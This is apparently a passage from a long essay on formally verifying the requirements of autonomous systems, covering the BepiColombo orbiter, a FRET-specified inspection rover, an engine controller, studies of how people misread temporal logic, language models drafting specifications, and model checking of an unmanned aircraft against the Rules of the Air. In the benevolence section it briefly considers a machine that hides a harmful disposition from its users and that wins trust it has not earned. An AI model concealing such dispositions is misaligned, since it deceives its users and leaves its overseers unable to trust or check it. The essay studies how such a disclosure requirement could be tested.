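Established tools could have found several of these errors. An engineer could build a small model of the orbiter, hold *r* at 70, and use a model checker to test whether the policy ever reaches the goal. The checker would immediately produce a counterexample. But it could not have detected that the goal left out the electronics, because it is not given the English version, so a person has to compare the two.

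### Starting from hazards

Vassev describes another route to requirements in MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, an interview that Muehlhauser conducted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This one starts from accidents and has four stages:

1. Identify the hazards, meaning the conditions that may lead to an accident.
2. Analyse how the system could get from a safe state to an accident through each hazard.
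3. Find the capabilities that the system needs in order to do its job and remain safe.
4. Derive requirements that prevent each hazard or reduce the harm, often in the form of self-* objectives.

Muehlhauser asked what requirements could increase confidence that a self-driving car would never injure a pedestrian, while still letting it drive normally. Vassev did not try to formalise "never injure". He proposed listing the critical situations in which a car is close to pedestrians and prescribing a response to each:

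| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The car works properly and is near a school or children | Slow down to 20 mph |
| The brakes are faulty and pedestrians are close | Turn off the engine |
| Snow, ice or poor visibility, with pedestrians close | Keep to a low speed, with lights and wipers on |

Each line is easy to formalise if the car's sensors can recognise the situation. But "never injure" follows from the list only if every response prevents injury and the situations cover every way the car could injure someone.

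The responses don't always prevent injury. Suppose the car is passing a school at 20 mph (8.9 m/s) when a child runs out 5 m ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 10 m to stop, so it hits the child without breaking any rule in the table. Turning off the engine when the brakes fail is also doubtful, since the car keeps rolling and in many cars the power steering stops working. Engineers would notice this if they went through the four stages again and treated each response as a possible new hazard.

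Checking that the list is complete is harder, but engineers can do it for a model. They can have a model checker search for a run that ends in injury without passing through any listed situation. If it finds one, they add the missing situation to the list. If it finds none, the list is complete for that model. The list may still be incomplete for a real street, because the search covers a person lying in the road behind a parked van only if somebody put such people and vans into the model.

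Situations can also occur together. Vassev mentions at least eight conditions: schools, crossing pedestrians, flat tyres, faulty steering, faulty brakes, snow, ice and poor visibility. If each can be present or absent, there are 256 combinations, and in some of them the response to one condition conflicts with the response to another. For example, a car with faulty brakes near a school may be unable to slow to 20 mph.

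Engineers could make the list formally complete by adding a default rule that the car slows down and stops in any unlisted situation. But ordinary driving must then be on the list, or the car would never go anywhere, and a car that mistakes a dangerous moment for ordinary driving will not apply the default. Traffic law supplies many more situations and responses but does not remove this problem.

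Vassev does not claim that such a list can be complete. He told MIRI that 100% safety is impossible, especially for a system in an open, unpredictable environment. In his 2015 article, he writes that engineers cannot identify at design time all the alternative behaviours a system may need. He explores as many as possible beforehand because he considers it complex and error-prone for the system to discover new ones during operation.

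Muehlhauser had also asked how much confidence formal methods add. For example, he suggested, a space probe might have a 70% chance of success with testing alone and 90% with formal verification as well. Vassev replied that his intuition was "up to 99% safety guarantee", depending on the system's complexity. He gave no figure for the same system without formal methods, so we can't tell from his answer how much they contribute. The 99% figure would also be hard to test. By the calculation used earlier for accident-free driving, engineers would need about 300 missions in a row without a failure to show a 99% success rate with 95% confidence.

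### What resists formalisation

Vassev told MIRI that engineers can formalise basically any property that they can measure, quantify or express as a function. He thinks that properties a system can partly satisfy are difficult, and often impossible, to formalise for verification. He also thinks that nobody can yet formalise human behaviour, ethics or feelings, and that engineers cannot, for example, express emotional bias as a meaningful system state.

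Soft goals are requirements that a system can satisfy partly. For BepiColombo, they include coping with lost communications and not taking protective action when radiation is "relatively low". Vassev and Hinchey note that such goals have no clear-cut condition for success, and recommend setting a desired degree of satisfaction, for example with a probability. Once someone has decided that "relatively low" means 50 or less, a tool can check the condition. It is harder to justify the number and the choice of what to measure. Vassev and Hinchey don't explain where 50 and 90 come from, and they declare the readings in sieverts, a unit for the effect of a radiation dose on human tissue. If the reading is an accumulated dose, it can never fall, so an orbiter that enters the state of high irradiation will never leave it.

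Ethics is also less uniform than Vassev's answer suggests. Engineers can formalise a rule that people have agreed on, such as a speed limit outside schools, but they have no formula for the judgement that led people to agree on it, or for when a careful driver should go even slower.

Vassev names liveness properties as an example of uncertainty that is hard to formalise. This can't be true of the notation. "The orbiter eventually reaches polar orbit" is ◇*polar* in temporal logic, and a KnowLang goal, which is a state to reach, expresses much the same thing. A mission would also need a deadline, and since engines fail and trajectories drift, engineers would probably want a probability as well:

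$$P\bigl(\Diamond_{\le T}\ \mathit{polar}\bigr) \ge p$$

This is still easy to write, but choosing *T* requires knowing how long the fuel and the equipment will last, and checking *p* requires failure rates for engines that may never have flown near Mercury. Vassev's remark makes more sense if he had these uncertainties in mind, and he goes on to say that statistical evidence about such systems may not be enough.

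Vassev is similarly pessimistic about proof. He says that deductive guarantees are available only for simple safety properties, because a complete proof of anything harder often never terminates. This limit applies to fully automatic proof search, which may run forever when a statement does not follow from the axioms. People who guide a theorem prover by hand can prove much more. For more complex properties, he suggests accepting probabilistic guarantees, which give less confidence, and combining them with proofs of the simpler properties.

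### Requirements from benevolence

Atkinson derives requirements from what people need to believe about a machine before they trust it. In his interview with Muehlhauser, he explains that people call a helper benevolent only if they believe, among other things, that it has "no hidden ill will". To give them grounds for this belief, he starts with a general requirement that the system provide information to its user. From this he derives a requirement that it volunteer information that matters to people, and then a requirement that it disclose harmful dispositions. To meet this last requirement, the system must recognise when its own behaviour could cause harm.

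Atkinson wanted these requirements to be formal in the sense of "complete according to best practices", with a recorded reason for each one. He did not mean expressed in logic, and he said it was too early to judge their quality. Writing the disclosure requirement in logic would in fact be simple:

$$\Box\,(\mathit{harmful\_disposition} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{disclosed})$$

This has the same form as the rule that Remote Agent's executive must inform tasks of a broken condition. But SPIN could check in its model whether a condition was broken, and there is no agreed way to check whether a machine has a harmful disposition. If the system reports nothing, it may have no such disposition, it may have failed to recognise one, or it may be hiding one. A tester could build a system with a known harmful disposition and see whether it discloses it. If it did, that would be some evidence that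 the system meets the requirement, but mostly for dispositions like the one the tester built in.

Another risk of deriving requirements from trust is that a system may win people's trust without deserving it. Atkinson says that he aims for "well-justified" trust, and that in many applications the biggest problem is that people trust machines too much. But to know whether trust is justified, someone has to check the machine as well as the user's opinion of it, so the requirement to disclose still needs a test.

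### What engineers have checked and adopted

The published work on BepiColombo covers finding and recording requirements. Vassev and Hinchey do not report checking the specification with a model checker or a theorem prover, and they list validating autonomy requirements as future work. Two years later, Vassev was still proposing a test bed in which engineers could validate self-* objectives by simulation. *Integration and promotion of autonomy with the ARE framework* describes the BepiColombo study as part of ARE's "successful validation". This can only mean that the method produced requirements for a realistic mission, since no spacecraft had been built to meet them.

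Vassev and Hinchey had gone somewhat further with an earlier language, ASSL. *Developing Experimental Models for NASA Missions with ASSL* (2010) describes generating working prototypes from formal models of NASA missions and experimenting with them in simulation. Such experiments can reveal a policy that doesn't achieve its goal.

Lero describes the applications of ARE as "a few proof-of-concept case studies", including BepiColombo and an electric-mobility platform from Volkswagen. It says that engineers could use the results to design autonomy features for BepiColombo, but names no mission that did so. Reluctance to use autonomy at all may partly explain this. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) describes a "culture of aversion from autonomy" in space applications, where the stakes are very high and there are few chances to demonstrate new software in space.

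ESA has continued to fund work on the problem. The description of its later project *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* states that the traditional process is no longer sufficient and that adaptive systems need different acceptance criteria, because a given input need not always produce the same expected result. Under the orbiter's policy, for example, moving up and moving down are both correct at a radiation level of 90. Testers can still check the outcome against a requirement that holds for either choice, much as Remote Agent's testers checked plans they could not predict. The Italian research institute FBK reports on another ESA activity, which defined a correct autonomous system in terms of safety and dependability and linked the definition to measures of quality.

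Newer research has not settled how to obtain the requirements. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) sets out a research agenda to 2030 that lists requirements engineering and testing for self-adaptive robots as open topics. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) leaves open what a spacecraft's top-level autonomy requirements should look like, how engineers should pass them down to subsystems, and how to evaluate autonomy during testing. ARE offers an answer to the first of these questions, but the BepiColombo specification shows how much can go wrong when engineers turn the checklist into formulas. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025), which cites Vassev and Hinchey's work on verifying autonomy requirements, takes the more modest approach of having engineers reuse patterns for common kinds of requirement. The paper also draws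 on work with FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English sentences into temporal logic.

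## An inspection rover: from English sentences to checked formulas

Several of the BepiColombo formulas differed in meaning from the English sentences they translated. NASA's Ames Research Center developed FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, to help avoid such mismatches. In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021), Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues used FRET while designing an autonomous inspection rover and checking the design against its requirements with existing tools.

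The rover is only a design, not part of a real mission. Four specialists in formal methods worked on it, one of whom was also the rover expert. The conditions were favourable because this small group decided what the rover was for, wrote the requirements, and could change the design whenever it caused problems for a tool.

The rover works indoors on a square grid of known size. An infrared component reports which cells are hotter than expected, and the rover has to visit them all, avoiding obstacles and recharging when necessary. A goal-reasoning agent picks the hottest unvisited cell as the next destination, or the charging station when the battery is too low. A vision component reports obstacles, a planner finds routes around them, and a plan-reasoning agent picks the shortest route.

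### Writing the requirements

The study started from hazards, as Vassev had suggested. The group identified 25, chiefly the loss of the rover and an inspection that ends before the rover has visited every hot cell. From these they derived three requirements on the whole system:

- R1: the rover does not run out of battery.
- R2: the rover does not collide with an obstacle.
- R3: the rover visits every hot cell it can reach.

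They then broke these down into 25 more detailed requirements, for a total of 28. Some of the remedies also changed the design. The group added a component to check that the starting cell, the charging station, the obstacles and the hot cells are all in different places. They also fixed the charging station's position in advance, so that the rover can always estimate whether it has enough charge to get back.

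R1.2, one of the detailed requirements under R1, shows how FRET works. In English, the charging station becomes the next destination "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". In FRET's language this becomes "if recharge GRA shall immediately satisfy goal = chargePosition", where GRA is the goal-reasoning agent. The sentence fills four of FRET's five fields:

| Field | In R1.2 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
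| Scope | empty | limits the rule to certain modes of operation |
| Condition | if recharge | triggers the rule |
| Component | GRA | names the part that must obey |
| Timing | immediately | says when the response is due |
| Response | goal = chargePosition | says what must be true |

From the sentence FRET generates this formula:

$$H\bigl((\mathit{recharge} \wedge (Y\,\neg\mathit{recharge} \vee \mathit{first})) \rightarrow \mathit{goal} = \mathit{charger}\bigr)$$

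The formula refers to earlier moments because the tools that check it accept only statements about the past. *H* means "at every moment so far", *Y* means "at the previous moment", and *first* is true only at the start of a run.

In the English requirement, "set to true" could refer to the moment when the flag goes up or to the whole time it stays up. The formula takes the first reading, because FRET's "if" applies only at the moment when the condition becomes true. A rover therefore satisfies R1.2 even if it chooses the charging station when the flag goes up and then heads for a hot cell instead while the flag is still up. The version of the agent that Bourbouh and colleagues checked keeps the charging station as its goal for as long as the flag is up, which is more than R1.2 requires.

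Leaving a field empty can also change the meaning. FRET treats a missing timing field as "eventually", as Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, a review of four projects. Someone who writes "the rover shall satisfy battery > 0" probably means "always", but the formula would hold if the battery were above zero just once. R1 is therefore written as "Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0". To help users notice such differences, FRET shows the meaning of each sentence in words and in a diagram, and lets users simulate the formula (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*).

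Seven of the 28 requirements needed the phrase "for all", as in "for all hot cells", which FRET did not support. The group wrote placeholders in these sentences and edited the generated code by hand, so the translation of these requirements into logic was not fully automatic.

### Proving that the battery lasts

No single component can keep the battery above zero, so the group gave each component a contract of assumptions and guarantees. A component may rely on its assumptions, which are usually about its inputs, and must deliver its guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. The rover meets R1 if every component keeps its contract and the guarantees together imply R1.

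In outline, the argument for R1 is short. Let *b* be the charge in the battery, $c_1$ the cost of the trip to the next goal, and $c_2$ the cost of going from that goal to the charging station. The rover sets out only if

$$b > c_1 + c_2$$

and otherwise the recharge flag goes up. On arrival it has $b - c_1$ left, which is more than $c_2$, so it can still reach the charging station. The same reasoning applies at the next goal, and at every goal after that. If the rover starts with enough charge to reach the charging station, the battery never runs out.

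The group drew the design in Simulink, a modelling program widely used in industry. CoCoSim then translated the design and its contracts for Kind2, an existing model checker. Kind2 proved R1 in under 20 seconds and had to analyse only two components, the battery monitor and the interface that passes movements to the hardware. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) had already applied FRET and CoCoSim to ten benchmark problems from Lockheed Martin.

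The proof assumes that the battery monitor reports the correct charge and that the wheels don't slip and use more energy than estimated. Somebody has to justify these assumptions in another way. The tools also automatically turn any requirement that mentions only a component's inputs into an assumption, as happened to R1.2 in the code that Bourbouh and colleagues print. This is harmless if another proof shows that the goal-reasoning agent satisfies R1.2. But if every component assumes a requirement and none guarantees it, the requirement has not been checked.

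Bourbouh and colleagues recorded the proof in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. Their argument for R1 depends on four claims: the FRET sentence matches the English, CoCoSim is trustworthy, the versions of the design in the different tools agree, and the result from Kind2 is valid. A person had to check by hand that the FRET sentence matched the English.

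### What the tools could not prove

The other two system requirements went less well:

| Requirement | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1: the battery lasts | Kind2, using contracts | Proof in seconds |
| R2: no collisions | None for the whole system | No model of the vision component |
| R2.5: no route crosses an obstacle | Theorem proving | Proof for a model of the planner |
| R3: the rover visits every reachable hot cell | Kind2, using contracts | Proof for grids up to 4 × 4 |
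| R3.3: the goal is the hottest unvisited cell | Kind2, on a simple version of the agent | Proof for grids up to 4 × 4 |
| R3.4: the rover takes the shortest route | Theorem proving | Proof for a model of the planner |
| The rover knows where it is | Physical testing | Still to do |

R3 was difficult because it involves a loop in which the agent picks a goal, the interface carries out the plan and reports back, and the agent picks again. A poster by Bourbouh and colleagues reports that Kind2 took about nine hours for a 4 × 4 grid and had not finished after two days for a 5 × 5 grid. State explosion may help explain this, since the record of cells the rover has visited can alone take 65,536 values on the smaller grid and about 34 million on the larger one.

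The group used Event-B for the planner. This method is based on theorem proving and did not suffer from this growth. They put six requirements into the model, and the prover completed most of the proof steps automatically. According to the 2025 review by Farrell and colleagues, four of the six are in the part of the model that holds its axioms. A prover takes axioms as given, so the proofs established only R2.5 and R3.4.

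The English version of R3.4 requires the shortest path to the goal, but the formula requires only the shortest of the paths the planner produced. A planner that produces a single long detour therefore satisfies the formula. Remote Agent's plan checker similarly failed to flag plans that were correct but wasteful.

R3.3 also lost something in translation. The English says that the goal must be the hottest cell the rover has not visited, unless the recharge flag is up. The formula, slightly simplified, is

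$$\neg\mathit{recharge} \rightarrow \forall i\,\bigl(\neg\mathit{visited}_i \rightarrow \mathit{heat}_{\mathit{goal}} \ge \mathit{heat}_i\bigr)$$

R3.3 requires the goal to be at least as hot as every unvisited cell, but it doesn't require the goal to be unvisited. A rover that kept returning to the hottest cell on the grid would satisfy R3.3, yet it would inspect nothing else and violate R3. Kind2 derived R3 from the contracts on small grids, so another contract presumably rules this behaviour out. The gap in R3.3 is a good reason to check detailed requirements against the general one they came from. Nobody has completed that check for R3 on a 5 × 5 grid.

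R2 failed for a different reason. R2.5 concerns the obstacles the planner knows about, and the group had no model of the component that detects them. Like the robot with the dead sensor, the rover could follow a correct plan straight into an obstacle its vision had missed. Bourbouh and colleagues acknowledge that everything depends on the rover knowing its position, which they could not verify formally. They suggest turning such requirements into runtime monitors.

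Luckcuck and Farrell, in an article for the European research project VALU3S, argue that engineers can formally verify autonomous systems if they have a clear specification, and that decisions based on explicit rules are often easier to verify than decisions by neural networks. The rover fits this view, because its agents follow rules like "choose the hottest cell" and the proofs about those rules mostly succeeded. But the rules were very simple and the grids tiny. The group had also replaced pairs of coordinates with single numbers to make the design easier for the tools to handle, and a team given a finished rover might not be able to change its design like this.

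An earlier project, *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), also used different techniques to verify different components of a simulated Mars rover. Researchers have since tried to automate more of the connections. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes regenerating the evidence for a nuclear inspection robot when its design changes. Bourbouh and colleagues also wanted to write requirements about probabilities. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) covers related requirements about expected consumption, such as the expected battery use of a mail-delivery robot.

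### An engine controller for comparison

In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) also used FRET to formalise the requirements for a system that is not autonomous, the controller of an airliner's jet engine. The pilot sets the thrust, and the controller delivers it while keeping the engine within its limits. An aerospace company supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 test cases. After ten months of monthly meetings with the company's engineers, the set had grown to 42 requirements, the original 14 plus 28 more detailed ones.

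Much of that time went into finding out what ordinary phrases meant. One requirement was that the controller must satisfy its "control objectives" under sensor faults and while tracking pilot commands. It included three examples of these objectives, which the engineers explained were the complete list. The test cases showed that a "sensor fault" meant a reading too far from its nominal value or no reading at all. The requirement also didn't specify when it should start and stop applying, which came up only in discussion.

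The company's engineers reviewed the detailed requirements for errors, but at least one oddity remained. Part of the condition for "tracking pilot commands" is

$$\mathit{pilotInput} \rightarrow \mathit{setThrust} = V_2$$

This part is true when the pilot gives no input, just as the obstacle rule is true when the sensor is dead. If a sensor then fails while the engine is running steadily at thrust $V_1$ and the other conditions hold, the requirement, read literally, obliges the controller to reach $V_2$, a thrust that nobody has asked for. Writing "and" instead of the arrow would have been closer to the English.

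Autonomy changed what the requirements cover more than it changed the work of writing them. Every engine requirement has a condition, usually about a fault or the pilot's commands, while 27 of the rover's 28 have none. The engine requirements do not cover which thrust would be sensible, because the pilot decides that. The rover's requirements have to cover the choice of goals and routes as well as the completion of the whole job. Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, argue that more autonomous robots need much stronger verification because no human is there to fall back on.

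These choices were also harder to check. Both projects needed "for all" statements, but in the engine these covered four sensors, which an engineer could list one by one, while in the rover they covered every cell on the grid and every route in the planner's set. R3, the requirement about finishing the job, was the one Kind2 ran out of resources checking.

The 2021 paper on the engine stops at the requirements, however, and in their later review Farrell and colleagues report difficulty attaching the contracts to the company's Simulink model, apparently because it was so large. Ordinary industrial size was an obstacle even without autonomy. Comparing the rover with the engine can't separate the effects of size and autonomy, because the rover's designers built their model to suit the tools and the engine's designers did not.

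### Checking requirements against each other

Once requirements are in logic, engineers can check them before anyone has written the program. Of the sanity checks that Rozier recommends, consistency requires only one run that satisfies the whole set, while realizability requires a system that complies whatever its environment does. Here is a pair of requirements for the rover's goal-reasoning agent:

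$$\Box\,(\mathit{recharge} \rightarrow \mathit{goal} = \mathit{charger})$$
$$\Box\,(\mathit{hot\_cell\_left} \rightarrow \mathit{goal} = \mathit{hottest})$$

Each line is reasonable on its own, and the two are consistent because both hold in any run where the battery lasts until the rover has visited every hot cell. But the agent does not control the recharge flag. If the flag goes up while a hot cell remains, the two lines require the goal to be in two different places at once, so no program can guarantee both for every possible battery behavior. R3.3 avoids the conflict because it applies only when the flag is down.

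The difference between the two checks is easy to see in symbols. Let *x* be the sequence of inputs, which the environment controls, *y* the sequence of outputs, which the system controls, and *φ* the requirements:

$$\text{consistent:}\quad \exists x\,\exists y\;\varphi(x,y) \qquad\qquad \text{realizable:}\quad \exists f\,\forall x\;\varphi(x,f(x))$$

Here *f* is a program that computes each output only from the inputs it has received so far. If battery failures are unpredictable, a requirement that a warning light come on one minute before every failure, and at no other time, is not realizable, because the program would need inputs it has not yet received.

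FRET includes a realizability check, which Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021) describe in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. Other tools offer one too, including EARS-CTRL, which *Just formal enough* (2017) describes. EARS-CTRL takes requirements written in EARS, a style of structured English that Rolls-Royce uses, and relies on software that tries to construct a controller directly from them.

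Engineers can make an unrealizable set of requirements realizable by adding an assumption. The pair above becomes realizable if they assume, for example, that the recharge flag is never raised while a hot cell remains. A proof that relies on this assumption, however, would not cover a rover that needs to recharge halfway through. Assumptions that contradict each other are worse, because no run satisfies them and every guarantee holds vacuously. A model checker can detect this if the engineer has it search for a run that satisfies all the assumptions.

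All these checks compare formulas with other formulas. They would miss the gap in R3.3, because its formula is consistent, realizable and not vacuous. To find the gap, someone has to compare the formula with what the group wanted.

### How well people read formulas

Two members of a research group at Brown University attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake while introducing temporal logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The incident led to *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people misunderstand the notation. The study included four rounds of questions over two years, three with students on a logic course (90, 57 and 11 students) and one with 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before.

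The participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. For example, "*x* holds after one or more steps" becomes $X(F(x))$, where *X* means "at the next moment" and *F* means "eventually". Researchers and students made similar errors. The most common source of errors was translating English into logic, which is what people do when they write formal requirements. Participants had difficulty with several operators, including "until". In this logic, "the door stays shut until the train stops" implies that the train eventually stops, but many English speakers would not infer that from the sentence.

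Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can predict what a robot will do from its specification. In *STL*, short for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic", 62 adults saw positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a temporal logic specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, at least one such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

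Participants got 45% right on average. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50% on average. Most of the errors were in the dangerous direction. Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed the blue team to lose.

The result needs some qualification because only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, and greater familiarity correlated weakly with higher accuracy (0.28). The task also required people to consider every plan that a specification allows, which a model checker could do for them. But deciding whether a specification is the right one takes much the same skill, since a reviewer has to imagine unwanted behaviour that the formula permits.

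Siu and colleagues also presented the specifications as indented English text and as decision trees, and found no significant difference from raw formulas. They did not test FRET, whose diagrams and simulations may help more. The engine company's engineers told Farrell and colleagues that the FRET versions were "much more clear" than the original English. But this is weak evidence that they understood the FRET versions better, because people in the MIT experiment were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

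Johann Schumann, a NASA Ames researcher who helped develop FRET, told Muehlhauser that for software of reasonable complexity he would assume "at least as many bugs in the specification as there are in the code". In his experience, a formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug. He gave no count to support this, but the engine's detailed requirements are about that long, and several contain the misplaced arrow.

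Running the system can expose such errors. In another project in the 2025 review, Farrell and colleagues built runtime monitors for a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages. When they used the monitors in simulation and on a physical test bed, they found and corrected mistakes in the requirements.

### Language models as translators

If people write formulas badly, a machine might do it better, and researchers are exploring large language models for this purpose. The subject took up much of a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in September 2025. Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering* that the participants could not agree on what a specification is. Some meant a description of what a program should do, while others counted nearly anything that software engineers produce, including code. They considered language models promising for writing formal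 specifications, but noted that the models do not guarantee correct results.

At the seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin presented early results from a comparison of how people and agents built on language models designed adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote specifications in correct syntax, but they lost track of context, committed to details too early and let the meanings of terms drift. One error of meaning led to others. He called the agents' output "specifictions". The human designers kept rewording the problem until its meaning was stable, and only then formalised it. Castillo-Effen's summary describes how the agents failed in 2025 but gives no error rates, and newer models may do better.

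His broader argument, which applies however good the model is, questions whether formalising requirements is translation at all, because the English may not contain the information that the formula needs. The engine controller supports this argument. Its 14 sentences did not define a sensor fault or specify when each rule should stop applying, so even a perfect translator could not have produced the 28 detailed requirements from them alone. A language model would have needed the test cases and the chance to question the engineers.

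Schumann described to Muehlhauser a general way to use software that nobody can trust, which is to check its answers. For example, a program that finds the prime factors of a large number may be too complicated to verify, but anyone can check its answer by multiplying the factors. Engineers could treat a language model the same way if they had an equally simple check for its formulas. Tools can confirm that a formula is well formed, consistent with the others and realizable. A human reader still has to judge whether it expresses what the engineers want, and the readers in the MIT experiment tended to approve specifications they should have rejected.

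People may find example runs easier to judge than formulas, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Alcino Cunha of the University of Minho told the Dagstuhl seminar about a large study of students learning Alloy, a specification language whose tool draws a counterexample when a formula is wrong. Of the hints his group tested, only the exact location of the error improved the students' immediate performance, and none improved what they remembered later.

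## Unmanned aircraft and the rules of the air: checking the decision-maker separately

The rover's designers had to write their own requirements, but an unmanned aircraft flies under rules that already exist. In the UK, pilots must follow the Rules of the Air. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and their colleagues at the University of Liverpool used model checking to try to prove that a program controlling an aircraft would follow some of these rules. Their work is probably the strongest argument that established techniques can check autonomous behaviour. They made the problem manageable by proving properties only of the program's decisions and leaving what then happens in the air to other methods.

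Fisher (2021) argues in the slides *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that existing approaches do not simply carry over to autonomous systems. Those approaches often assume that engineers can identify every hazard beforehand and that the hazards will stay the same for the life of the system. He argues that in uncertain surroundings, engineers need to verify why a system makes its decisions as well as what it does.

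### A small program that makes the choices

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in an article also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe a three-layer design. The bottom layer is hardware, such as sensors and engines. The middle layer is continuous control, such as an autopilot that can fly to a given destination. The top layer is a "rational agent", a program with explicit reasons for its choices. The agent chooses the destination, passes it to the autopilot, and chooses again only if something unexpected happens, such as a fault.

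A rational agent of this kind has beliefs, goals and plans. Webster and his co-authors stress that these words are metaphors. A belief is an entry in the program's database, such as "altitude 1,000", and a goal is an entry for something the program is meant to bring about. A plan consists of a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. In an example from the 2013 article, the trigger is the goal of eating, and the condition is that the agent believes it has money and no food. The actions are to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record that it has eaten.

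This division helps because a model checker needs a limited number of states to search. A control system deals with speeds and distances that can take infinitely many values, but the agent rarely uses those values directly. The lower layers send it only a yes-or-no signal for whether some threshold has been reached.

### Three rules out of 15,000 words

The Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), chose three rules:

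- When two aircraft approach roughly head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The first rule tests whether the aircraft can avoid others, and the third covers a decision that needs a human's approval. The first two can conflict when an aircraft near an aerodrome meets another head-on. The group looked for unambiguous rules and left out those about specific heights and distances, because their model contained neither. Success with these three rules is therefore weak evidence of success with vaguer ones.

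The group wrote two versions of the decision-maker. One was a simple set of reactions, which they checked with SPIN, the model checker that NASA had used on Remote Agent. The other was a rational agent with 44 plans, written in a language called Gwendolen. The agent taxied, took off, navigated, avoided other aircraft and landed. A sensor unit, a navigation manager and an air traffic controller sent it messages. The model included these messages, which might or might not arrive, but not the airspace or other aircraft.

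### Turning right as a formula

For the simple version, the head-on rule became

$$\Box\,(\mathit{approaching} \rightarrow \mathit{direction} = \mathit{right})$$

For the rational agent, the group added an operator *B*, meaning "the agent believes":

$$\Box\,(B\,\mathit{approaching} \rightarrow B\,\mathit{right})$$

The formula requires that whenever the agent believes something is approaching, it also believes its own direction is to the right. The rule as written in English applies only when the aircraft are in the air, roughly head-on and in danger of colliding. The formula omits these conditions, so the sensor unit has to confirm them before it sends an alert.

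Both versions satisfied all three rules. To test whether the check could find a mistake, the group altered the rational agent so that avoiding a collision no longer took priority over navigation. Near an aerodrome, the altered agent began turning right to avoid the other aircraft and then turned left to navigate. The model checker found a violation of the head-on rule.

The formula would miss some other mistakes. In the group's printed plan, the agent sets its direction to the right before it adds the belief that something is approaching. The alert from the sensor unit is a separate entry. If no other plan adds the belief, the formula tests only whether the aircraft keeps to the right once it has started avoiding. An agent that ignored the alert would pass vacuously, like the robot with the dead sensor. The group could have caught this with a second formula requiring every alert to lead eventually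 to a turn.

The conflict between the first two rules raises a similar problem. In the SPIN version, the left-turn rule has an exception for when something is approaching. The version for the rational agent drops the exception:

$$\Box\,(B\,\mathit{changing\_heading} \wedge B\,\mathit{near\_aerodrome} \wedge \neg B\,\mathit{told\_otherwise} \rightarrow \neg B\,\mathit{right})$$

If the agent met these conditions while believing something was approaching, one formula would require it to believe it was going right and the other would forbid that belief. The agent passed both checks, so this combination never occurs. An agent can sensibly prevent it by suspending navigation while avoiding the other aircraft. But an agent that kept navigating and never recorded the other aircraft would also pass both checks.

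### Checking behaviour that nobody can predict

The Liverpool group's model checker, AJPF, works on the agent program itself, whereas the Remote Agent group had to rewrite Lisp code by hand before SPIN could search it. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which by then could run Java programs directly on a modified virtual machine. The machine can return to an earlier point in a run and take a different branch, so when a message might or might not arrive, AJPF explores both possibilities and checks the formula in each.

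Fisher and Dennis's tutorial *Verifiable Autonomy* illustrates the idea with a short program. It picks a number from 1 to 4 at random, then moves one step at a time towards 2 and stops there. Nobody can predict which number it will pick, but there are only four possible runs, so a tool can follow them all and confirm that each one reaches 2.

The designers of an unmanned aircraft cannot predict which way it will be flying in ten minutes, because they don't know what messages it will receive. They can still prove that it never breaks the formula for the head-on rule, because the proof covers every choice the agent could make on every combination of messages in the model. The proof does not cover any kind of message that the analysts left out of the model.

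### A stale fuel reading

Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the work to 23 properties in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014). Fifteen came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice that people expect of a competent pilot even where no rule requires it. One of these requires the agent to stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete, which the group had to state for a program although no one would need to tell a pilot.

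Other requirements lost more in translation. "Pay attention to instructions from air traffic control" became

$$\Box\Diamond\, B\,\mathit{polled\_ATC}$$

This requirement means that the agent repeatedly requests updates from the air traffic control subsystem. An agent that did so regularly but ignored every reply would still satisfy it.

The head-on rule changed as well:

$$\Box\,(B\,\mathit{intruder} \rightarrow \Diamond\, B\,\mathit{avoidance\_mode})$$

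The formula now requires only that the agent switch to avoidance mode, and a separate route planner is supposed to steer the aircraft to the right. The same formula also represents the commander's duty to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. Webster and colleagues consider this adequate because switching modes is the only measure their agent can take.

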